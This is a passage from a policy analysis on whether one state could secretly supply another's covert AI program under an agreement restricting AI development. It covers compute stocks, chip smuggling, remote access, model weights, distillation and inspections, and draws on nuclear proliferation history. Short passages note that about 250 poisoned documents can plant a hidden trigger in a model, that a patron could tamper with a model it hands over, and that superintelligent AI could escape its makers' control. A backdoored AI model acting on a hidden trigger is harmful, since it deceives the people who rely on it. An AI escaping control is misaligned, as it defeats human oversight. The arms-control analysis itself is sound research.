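*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. The stock had tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports more recent growth of 2.6 times in a year. If the 20 million describes the end of 2025 and growth continued at that pace, the world had roughly 40 million by autumn 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

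About 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If the total stock is 40 million, those shares would put about 29 million in the United States, 4 million in China and 7 million everywhere else. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

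A government also may not control the chips in a large data center on its territory. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If an American company owns the chips, the government couldn't easily lend them to a covert program without the company noticing.

Far fewer states could therefore act as patrons for a covert AI program than could for a nuclear program. Pakistan is on Kroenig's list of nuclear suppliers, but it has nowhere near 300,000 H100-equivalents to lend. Epoch AI calculated that an American national AI project could gather about 27 million.

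An outside supplier can make a big difference even to a country with its own chip industry. CFR, the American think tank, estimated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would be an enormous, open sale of about three million H100-equivalents. A patron helping in secret would have to send much less.

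### What chip smuggling shows

Smuggling of American chips shows how many chips can cross a border even when a powerful government is trying to stop them, though it isn't an example of a patron's help, because the American government opposes it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

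Epoch estimated the number in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumed about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

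Other estimates are a little lower but overlap with Epoch's. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and got 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligent AI, uses a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

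The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them. In the largest case so far, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Trade records suggest another route through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The discrepancy doesn't show that Malaysia's government was involved.

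Enforcement is difficult because the American agency responsible has few resources and no complete list of where the chips are, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. China doesn't help enforce the ban, since selling the chips is legal there.

Many separate buyers hold the smuggled chips, so no single program has all 660,000 H100-equivalents in China. One dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A government could try to gather the chips, but taking them from so many companies would be hard to keep quiet. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a New York Times report that China's military also tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips directly, both before and after the export controls, reportedly for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. The military kept buying Nvidia's chips even as it used more of Huawei's, which suggests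 that a domestic supply doesn't remove the demand for foreign help.

### Shipping chips or sharing a data center

A patron could ship chips to the recipient or give it remote access to part of the patron's own data centers.

| | Chips shipped to the recipient | Remote use of the patron's data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months if a data center is ready; about two years if the recipient has to build one | As soon as the patron frees up capacity |
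| What outsiders might notice | Shipments, construction, power lines, cooling equipment | Unexplained use of capacity, network traffic, talkative staff |
| Patron's power to cut off help | Can stop new chips, spare parts and technical support | Can end access at once |

The construction time comes from the Horinger campus. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that workers began clearing the land in October 2023 and that the first AI building was running by June 2025. On average, the campus's buildings have taken about two years to go from a bare shell to nearly full operation. Epoch tracked the work in satellite pictures and could tell that buildings were in use from the spinning fans on their cooling towers and, in one case, from cars parked outside.

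Horinger holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. At the same ratios, 300,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the world's largest AI data center had in June 2025, would need about 630 megawatts and cost about $24 billion. More efficient chips would need less power but would still fill a very large site. A recipient could spread the chips over several smaller buildings, but using them all to train one model would then be harder. Even if the patron gave the chips away, the recipient would have to hide a lot of construction.

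Using chips remotely avoids the need to build a data center, and companies already do it on a large scale. ChinaTalk describes ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, using huge clusters of chips outside China. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent foreign compute, with some limits on the customer and the use. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act in the US Congress want to close that gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't tell how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

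ByteDance's rentals show that distance is not much of a technical obstacle to using rented computing power. They are commercial deals, so they aren't evidence that any government is sponsoring a secret program. But a government that wanted to help a covert program could use a cloud company as cover, and the company might not know what its customer was really doing.

Remote help would be harder to hide under an agreement with inspections, because inspectors would watch the largest data centers first. The patron would have to disguise the recipient's work as its own or run it at an undeclared site. There, it would have to hide the construction and the power supply, just as the recipient would have had to do at home.

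The patron would probably prefer remote use because it would keep more leverage. The Soviet Union lost most of its hold over China's enrichment program once it had delivered the machines to Lanzhou, but a government that lends a data center can cut off access years later. It might also be able to copy the models the recipient trains there. A recipient that feared losing access or having its models copied would want the chips on its own soil. It could start with remote access while it built a data center, as long as the patron agreed to send chips later.

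### The hidden project in "AI 2040: Plan A"

"AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most detailed public estimate of what a covert AI program could do. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, use sales records to find existing chips, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, reports that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of the chips. If one side secretly used the remaining 1.5 percent, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

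The 1.5 percent seems to be close to the worst case. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research, quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million at that time.

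The hidden project is slow because it has little compute for research. About half of the 200 million goes to AI research and development, so the hidden project has one two-hundredth as much research compute as the open projects combined. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having a tenth of the compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

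If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, 200 times less compute makes progress about 62 times slower. Work that would take two months with all the open research compute would take the hidden project about ten years. At the fast end of the range, the hidden project would be only 18 times slower, and in ten years it would make nearly seven months' worth of open progress. Whether ten years is a safe estimate therefore depends on how fast an unrestricted intelligence explosion would be, and nobody has observed one.

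The AI Futures Project says members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, mostly because they don't know how fast software is improving now. The scenario also assumes that the two countries can eventually prevent the theft of model weights.

Critics have focused on algorithms. A hidden project can't easily get more chips, but it can read published research, so the scenario lets compute grow and tries to restrict new algorithms. One commenter on the group's announcement argues that this doesn't go far enough, because researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but gives no source. Both could be partly right, since a small project might be unable to discover such an algorithm but able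 to use a published one.

Another drawback of letting compute grow is what the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder," extra chips that governments could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement broke down. The extra chips would also make a patron more useful to a covert program. A government that diverted 1.5 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents would have 300,000 to lend, but the same share of 200 million would be 3 million.

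### What another 300,000 would add

Suppose a patron has 20 million H100-equivalents and secretly diverts 1.5 percent of them, or 300,000, to a project that already has 500,000. Today the patron would have to be the United States, since 20 million is about half of the world's estimated stock. If the world had 200 million, as in the scenario, a country with China's present share would have at least 20 million.

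The project's total rises from 500,000 to 800,000, or 1.6 times as much. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a tenfold change in compute changes the speed of progress sixfold, so speed rises with compute to the power of log₁₀(6), or about 0.78. Since 1.6^0.78 is about 1.44, the project works 44 percent faster and finishes ten years of work in just under seven. The group's 80 percent range gives a gain of between 29 and 53 percent, which would save between 2.3 and 3.5 years. If speed rose in proportion to compute, the work would take six years and three months.

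The saving also depends on when the help arrives and how long it lasts.

| How the 300,000 arrive | Years to finish | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 10 | 0 |
| Remote use from the start, never cut off | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Shipped chips, running after two years | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Remote use from the start, cut off after two years | 9.1 | 0.9 |

On these assumptions, the delay in housing shipped chips would set the project back only about seven months, while losing remote access after two years would set it back more than two years. A recipient that doubted its patron's loyalty would do better to wait for the chips than to rely on remote access. The calculation assumes the chips stay equally useful throughout, though by the end they would be old and some would have failed.

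The gain would probably be less than proportional to the added computing power. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but someone still has to think of the experiments and interpret the results, and some experiments can't start until others finish. If the help were remote, the two groups of chips would also be in different countries and difficult to combine for a single large training run. Moving large amounts of data between the sites could also attract attention.

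For a fast-growing company, 300,000 H100-equivalents is not a lot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. At a steady rate of growth, OpenAI would have gone from 500,000 to 800,000 in about four months. A hidden project can't grow that fast, so the same number of chips could save it years. If it began at the start of 2029 and needed exactly ten years without help, it would finish at the end of 2038. With the chips, it would finish near the end of 2035. The scenario's plan is to delay superintelligence until 2040, so a covert project finishing three years earlier would use up a good part of whatever margin the plan had.

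A patron's chips help most when a program has few of its own, provided it has engineers who can use them. If a project already had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the supplement's median, another 300,000 would speed it up by only about 15 percent and cut ten years of work to about 8.7. The same addition would make a project with just 100,000 work nearly three times as fast.

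## Could a patron supply the models and the people?

A patron could send a covert program a finished AI model within hours but could never take it back. The model would probably save the program only about a year, because the program could otherwise start from an openly released model a few months behind the best. Experts on loan would matter more to a country that has never trained a large model, though AI agents can already do some of their work.

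### What the weights leave out

Model weights are far easier to move than anything a nuclear patron sent. By A. Q. Khan's account, the centrifuge equipment that Pakistan sent to China filled 135 planes. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), weights can take up terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection and fits on a portable drive.

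The nearest nuclear equivalent to giving a model would be giving complete weapons, which France, China and the Soviet Union all stopped short of doing. A model is also easier to give than a bomb, because the patron keeps its own copy and the recipient can run as many copies as its chips allow.

The recipient would still need those chips and the software to run the model efficiently on them. It could train the model further for its own purposes. Building a better successor is much harder because it takes training data, training code and experienced staff. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium did release the data and training code for its national model along with the weights, so developers can share them if they want to.

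Developers also use practice tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists purchased environments among the things Chinese developers get from the United States. A generous patron could copy all of this for the recipient, and the only thing it couldn't copy is its own staff's experience.

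The patron's government may not have any model weights to give. Private companies own the leading American models, so American officials would have to get a company's cooperation or take a copy without it. China's government would have less to add, because Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their best models.

Once a patron has handed over the weights, its only leverage is whatever else the recipient wants from it, such as chips, advice or the next model. It also can't control who gets them next. Pakistan passed papers from China's bomb design on to Libya, and a model would be easier to pass on. A cautious patron could offer only remote access, as it could with chips, but the recipient could save the model's answers and train its own model on them.

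The patron could also tamper with the model before sending it. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger. He thinks China's government already worries about relying on foreign models, because their developers could build in a worldview or a trigger, or cut off access in a crisis. A recipient would have similar doubts about a patron's model, because it could check within minutes that the model worked but might never be sure that it hadn't been tampered with.

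### Distillation without permission

A state with no patron can get some of the same benefit by distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. The researchers assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train one of Alibaba's models further. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers who are short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

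The researchers published their method, so a covert program could learn it. Reuters reported, based on more than 80 papers and patents, that Chinese military researchers had already used it to train defense systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither company was acting as a patron.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the practice significantly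 shortened their timelines and cut their costs. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also described a gray market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass questions to American models and hide who is asking.

China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complained that the advisory offered no evidence. The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distill Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

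Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several campaigns into one list.

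Anthropic has provided better evidence that distillation happened on a large scale. It has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four of the companies, including 28.8 million to Alibaba and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects these figures and warns that nobody has verified them independently.

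How much distillation helped is harder to establish. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing favors the second view. On an index of more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The advisory dates the campaigns from "at least late 2024", when most of that period was over. By November 2025, after about a year of alleged distillation, the lead had grown back to about 9 points. Distillation could still have kept the lead from growing further, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores don't show how much of China's progress was its own and how much its companies copied.

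A patron could remove two drawbacks of distillation for a covert program. Companies can block suspicious accounts, and the NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so a program working without permission can't fully trust its data. A patron could provide unlimited answers and promise not to alter them.

### Starting from an open model

A program can also download an open model without deceiving anyone. Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones depend on the measure used.

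| Measure | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|
| Time to match an earlier leading score (December 2026) | 93 days |
| Broad capabilities index, average | About 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest lag, for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla gives the two middle figures, the first of which is from Epoch AI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports the longest lag, which may matter most to a government that wants AI for spying or attacks.

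Open models and distillation can only bring a program close to the level other developers have reached. If an agreement stopped open progress, a covert program would soon catch up with the best public models and have nobody left to copy. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that today's gap matters less than what it would become if American companies slowed down.

The lag still gives a rough idea of how much time a patron's weights would save. Suppose an agreement froze public models at their present level, and a covert program had 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times less compute makes research six times slower, the program would progress about 2.6 times more slowly than OpenAI. It would need about ten months to make up a four-month lag, or eight to eighteen months for lags of 93 days to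 seven months.

A patron that gave the program the best model weights would save it that time. By the same rule, 300,000 extra H100-equivalents would save about three years of a ten-year project, so the chips would help more.

The estimate could be off in either direction. OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers, so the program's disadvantage in research might be smaller than the totals imply. But the program's staff would probably be less experienced. The lags also exclude unreleased models. Lohn noted in April 2026 that outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's new Mythos model, which he thought gave China a reason to steal it. A patron that shared an unreleased model would save the recipient more time than the lags suggest.

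### Lent experts and AI agents

Nuclear patrons sent people because drawings weren't enough, and designs alone aren't enough for some AI technology either. Lohn's example is the machines that print the finest features on chips. They are hard to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. He also treats the tacit knowledge needed to train models as worth acquiring separately from the weights.

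There seems to be no reliable public count of the people who could run a frontier training project from start to finish. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories doesn't require direct access to a leading model's full weights. Strict security would affect only the small groups that work on the model directly. A project's core team may therefore be quite small, which would make it easier for a patron to lend.

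The skill isn't confined to one country either. The six companies in the American advisory all train large models, regardless of what they copied. By some measures, almost half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and Lohn describes Chinese programs to tempt or pressure them to return. A covert program in China would have little need for a patron's experts. A country with plenty of money and chips but no experienced team would need them much more, as Libya needed engineers.

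AI agents might fill part of that gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates OpenAI published in November of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A recipient would need that coding skill first, because donated weights are useless until someone gets the model running well on the available chips. This could take substantial work if the patron trained the model for Nvidia's chips and the recipient has Huawei's.

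OpenAI's researchers were also there to choose the tasks and notice the failures. When an agent fails more than half the time, a team without experts may not be able to tell which results to trust. Perón had a similar problem in Argentina, where nobody in his government could tell that his fusion expert was wrong. OpenAI told the press that humans are "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

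The success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so the need for lent experts could fall quickly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was more cautious that month in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a podcast on whether AI will soon improve itself. He said the laboratories' published data were not strong evidence that researchers' jobs would soon be fully automated. The November figures, which came after he spoke, still show agents failing at most of the longer tasks.

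Agents also need compute, which a covert program has little of. Some OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, according to Udinmwen. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that as AI improves, a country with more compute effectively has more researchers and can run more experiments at once. A program that replaces experts with agents therefore eases its shortage of people but worsens its shortage of chips, which makes a patron's data center more useful to it and the patron's staff less useful.

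The patron could also send some of its expertise as files. Lohn observes that companies are writing down how they work so that AI agents can use it, which puts more of their know-how into a form that spies can copy. A patron could copy it too. Neighbors at Dimona noticed the French engineers and their French number plates, and files would be much harder to spot.

### What stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union

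A government that can't find a patron might steal a model instead. The best-known precedent is Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

Historians generally estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program one to two years. David Holloway's estimate in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is slightly longer, since he thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. The program's test of a lighter, more powerful bomb of Soviet design in September 1951 also suggests that the saving was fairly short.

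Espionage didn't save more time because the Soviet Union also lacked uranium, which spies couldn't send. Soviet teams searching defeated Germany found about 100 tons of it. The physicist Yuli Khariton later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, told him this had saved about a year. The captured uranium may therefore have saved as much time as the secrets from Los Alamos.

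Stolen weights would be more useful than Fuchs's notes, because they are the finished product rather than a description of how to make it. Soviet scientists had to check the stolen information with their own calculations and experiments, in case it was wrong or a trick, and then build the factories. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. But chips are still the scarce part, as uranium was, so stolen weights would do little for a program that lacked chips.

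A patron's main advantage over theft is that it can supply what a thief couldn't copy or didn't know to look for. It can explain why its staff made particular choices, warn the recipient about methods that failed, and send improved versions. Khan's stolen centrifuge plans lacked this kind of explanation. A stolen model is safer in one respect, because its owner probably didn't sabotage it, though a company that expected theft might have.

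States with strong intelligence services may not need a patron for weights, because they may be able to steal them. AI Frontiers describes the highest of RAND's five security levels as meant to stop spy agencies that can put more than 1,000 people on an operation. Nevo said in 2025 that nobody knew how to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that attackers couldn't extract its weights. A smaller state would find such a theft much harder and would have more reason to ask a patron for a copy.

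### Which barriers remain?

Montgomery accepts that digital technologies are harder to control than centrifuges, but he expects them to meet the same barriers once they arrive. He discusses AI as a tool for hiding or finding nuclear programs, so applying his argument to a covert AI program takes it further than he did.

His argument is strong for his example of 3D printing. Anyone can email the file for a centrifuge part, but printing a usable one takes special machines, controlled powders and a good deal of tacit knowledge. Model weights are different because they run on fairly standard computers. A recipient therefore faces low barriers to running a model, though higher ones to improving on it.

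| Barrier | Running a given model | Building a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One file | Weights, data, code and practice tasks |
| Tacit knowledge | Modest, mostly about serving software | High, but falling as agents improve |
| Industrial base | Chips and electricity | Many more of both |
| Management | Modest | High, since someone must choose which experiments deserve scarce chips |

Montgomery's claim that imports can push a program onto a worse path is also weaker for AI. Pakistan couldn't easily abandon Khan's centrifuge after planning its plant around it, but an AI program can replace an unsatisfactory model in days. The risk is greater for training methods. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may stop innovating and have to wait for others' breakthroughs. A covert program that had only copied other models would struggle to advance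 once it ran out of better ones.

Bad management would do as much damage to a covert AI program as it did in Iraq. Hussein Kamel demanded drastic changes whenever progress seemed slow, which wasted centrifuge rotors. The same habit would waste chips, and frightened staff could hide a failed training run as easily as a failed test.

Domestic manufacturing is the barrier that has changed least, because almost no country can make leading AI chips. A recipient could have a copy of the world's best model and still depend on others for every chip needed to run it.

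## Would a state sponsor a forbidden AI program, and would it be caught?

A government would probably have less reason to sponsor another country's forbidden AI program than France or China had to help with a bomb. The United States and China have most of the chips, and either could run a secret program of its own. More likely sponsors are a power that stays outside the agreement and a member that wants to be able to deny its involvement. Other governments would probably discover a loan of several hundred thousand chips, though perhaps not before the chips had helped the program. Nobody can test these judgments yet, because no such agreement exists.

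### Why governments helped with the bomb

Kroenig explains nuclear help by asking whom a new nuclear power hurts. A state that can send its army into another country largely loses that option once the other country has the bomb. Its threats become less credible, its allies may doubt its protection, and regional crises can drag it in. A state that could never have intervened loses much less. Kroenig concludes that a government is most likely to give sensitive help when:

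- it isn't strong enough to project military power over the recipient;
- it shares an enemy with the recipient;
- it can resist pressure from a superpower.

France and Israel fit the theory fairly well. Egypt was Israel's main enemy and was helping the Algerian rebels whom France was fighting. But France wasn't immune to American pressure, since its foreign minister feared sanctions when he signed the Dimona deal. China and Pakistan shared two adversaries, India and the Soviet Union.

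Soviet help to China is harder to explain, because Soviet forces could easily have reached China. Kroenig argues that Moscow cared more about weakening the United States. Soviet leaders changed their minds, and by the late 1960s they were considering an attack on China's nuclear forces. This reversal supports his theory better than their original decision does.

Pressure to withhold help works best on governments that need a superpower's protection. Kroenig argues that such a government will usually decide helping another country isn't worth angering its protector. In 1985, for example, Argentina considered supplying Libya with nuclear reprocessing facilities but backed out after the United States objected.

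The rival explanation, which many analysts assume, is that governments desperate for hard currency sell nuclear technology and ignore the danger. Kroenig tested economic motives against his data on nuclear transfers and found no support for them. George Michael of the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center was not persuaded when he reviewed Kroenig's book. He thought North Korea had helped Syria mainly for money, and that money also mattered in Russia's help to Iran and held A. Q. Khan's network together.

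Strategic and commercial motives are hard to separate, because a supplier with a strategic aim usually wants money or technology in return. France charged Israel a high price, and Pakistan gave China centrifuge technology in return for its help. The distinction matters more for AI, because renting out chips is already an ordinary business. If money is enough, possible sponsors include governments with no strategic reason to help.

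Competition among suppliers could also make help easier to get. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union kept states from getting the bomb this way, but that the conditions that allowed this may be weakening. An AI agreement would similarly depend on both the United States and China refusing to compete for clients.

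### What the nuclear patrons had promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers it recognizes from helping other states get the bomb. But it didn't apply to the main patrons when they gave their most important help.

| Supplier and recipient | Main period of help | Did the treaty bind the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China | 1950s, until 1960 | No, it didn't exist yet |
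| France to Israel | 1957–1965 | No, it didn't exist yet |
| China to Pakistan | Early 1980s | No, China joined in 1992 |
| Pakistan to North Korea | From about 1998 | No, Pakistan never joined |
| North Korea to Syria | About 2001–2007 | Partly, until North Korea withdrew in 2003 |

France also joined only in 1992, so the treaty didn't cover its reprocessing contract with Pakistan either. North Korea had joined as a country without nuclear weapons, so the treaty's ban on helping other countries get them didn't apply to it. But a narrower rule did, which required international inspection of certain nuclear exports.

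These cases therefore can't show whether a promise not to help would restrain a patron. The closest test is China's behavior after it joined the treaty in 1992. Pakistan bought ring magnets from China three years later, though Beijing may not have controlled the sale. China did not promise to withhold help from uninspected nuclear facilities until 1996, after American protests. The treaty may have contributed to that change, but so may China's growing power. Kroenig observes that China once favored spreading the bomb to poorer countries and turned against it as it became the leading power in its region.

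### Who might sponsor an AI program?

Kroenig's conditions suggest that the countries best able to help a covert AI program are less likely than others to do so. In the 1950s France was a second-rank power, but it had reactors and engineers that Israel badly needed. Today most of the compute is in the United States and China, which also have the most military influence to lose if another state acquired a very powerful AI.

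Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could be useful patrons too. But all three depend on the United States for their security, which makes them easy to pressure. American opposition led Taiwan to give up its nuclear weapons program.

A patron might also fear the AI itself. Pakistan's bomb threatened India, but China had little reason to expect Pakistan to use it against China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that superintelligent AI could escape its makers' control and would be a danger to everyone, wherever it was built. A government that believed this would have no reason to help even a close ally build such an AI, but a skeptical government could reason as France and China did.

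A government willing to help a covert AI program might still prefer to keep its chips. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider. A government with 300,000 spare H100-equivalents could use them itself, keep the resulting model and avoid trusting foreigners with the secret. It couldn't use any computing time it lent out. It would probably share model weights more readily, because it could give away a copy and keep its own.

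That leaves three kinds of sponsor with a plausible motive.

| Possible sponsor | Why it might help | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A power outside the agreement | It has broken no promise and wants an ally against the members | It can't buy new chips, and members may impose sanctions or attack |
| The United States or China | It wants a secret program that it can blame on someone else | It would have to share the results with another government |
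| A smaller member with large data centers | Money, or protection from a stronger friend | Inspectors in its data centers and pressure from both leading powers |

A power outside the agreement has the clearest motive to sponsor a forbidden program, but its help would lose value quickly. Members would refuse to sell it new chips, and its old ones would soon be outdated. It might do better to pool its chips with another outsider. That would be closer to an alliance than to sponsorship, since neither could spare much for the other.

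States have been able to deny helping secret weapons programs before, at least partly. France let companies finish its work at Dimona, and Pakistan's government blamed Khan for his exports. A state that sponsored an AI program could blame a cloud company. But under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, each member would give inspectors a register of its AI chips, with serial numbers where available. If inspectors found the hidden chips, they might be able to use the register to identify the owner. A sponsor that sent only model weights would be harder to identify, unless very few developers had a model that good.

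No government or major news organization seems to have documented one state secretly supplying another's AI program. The closest known cases are commercial rentals of foreign data centers, smuggling, and distillation. In the last two, the supposed supplier was trying to stop the transfer. On the nuclear side, Kroenig's book cites Russia's work in Iran as an example of a declining power becoming more willing to supply nuclear technology. But the power reactor Russia built at Bushehr doesn't count as sensitive assistance under his definition.

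### What a ban on helping would cover

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a full draft agreement. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some near-leading models of 2025. It would also ban research that could bring superintelligence closer.

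The draft's ban on helping is much broader than the nuclear treaty's. It applies to every member and covers help with prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing," supplying chips or arranging collaboration. Scher and colleagues wanted the ban to fully cover projects spread over several countries. In their example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would have a duty to stop it.

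Remote access is the weakest part of the draft's rules on outsiders. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, but could rent computing power to them. Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors to notice if a customer uses the rented computing power for banned training, and say that members could prohibit the rentals if necessary. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that only the MIRI draft mentioned restricting outsiders' access to the cloud, and only two others would make providers check who their customers are.

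The draft would also be hard to enforce against the two countries that lead it. Any member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve the inspection first, so either could block an inspection of a program it was sponsoring. The agreement's technical staff would also have to share everything they learned with both governments, so if either were sponsoring a program, it would know what the inspectors suspected.

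Scher and colleagues accept this arrangement because they don't think either power would join an agreement it couldn't control. They expect each to rely on its own intelligence agencies as well. A veto couldn't stop the other side from spying, but it could delay the inspection needed to confirm what the spies had found. Even without a veto, states might not demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection that the host can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

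### Would other governments find the chips?

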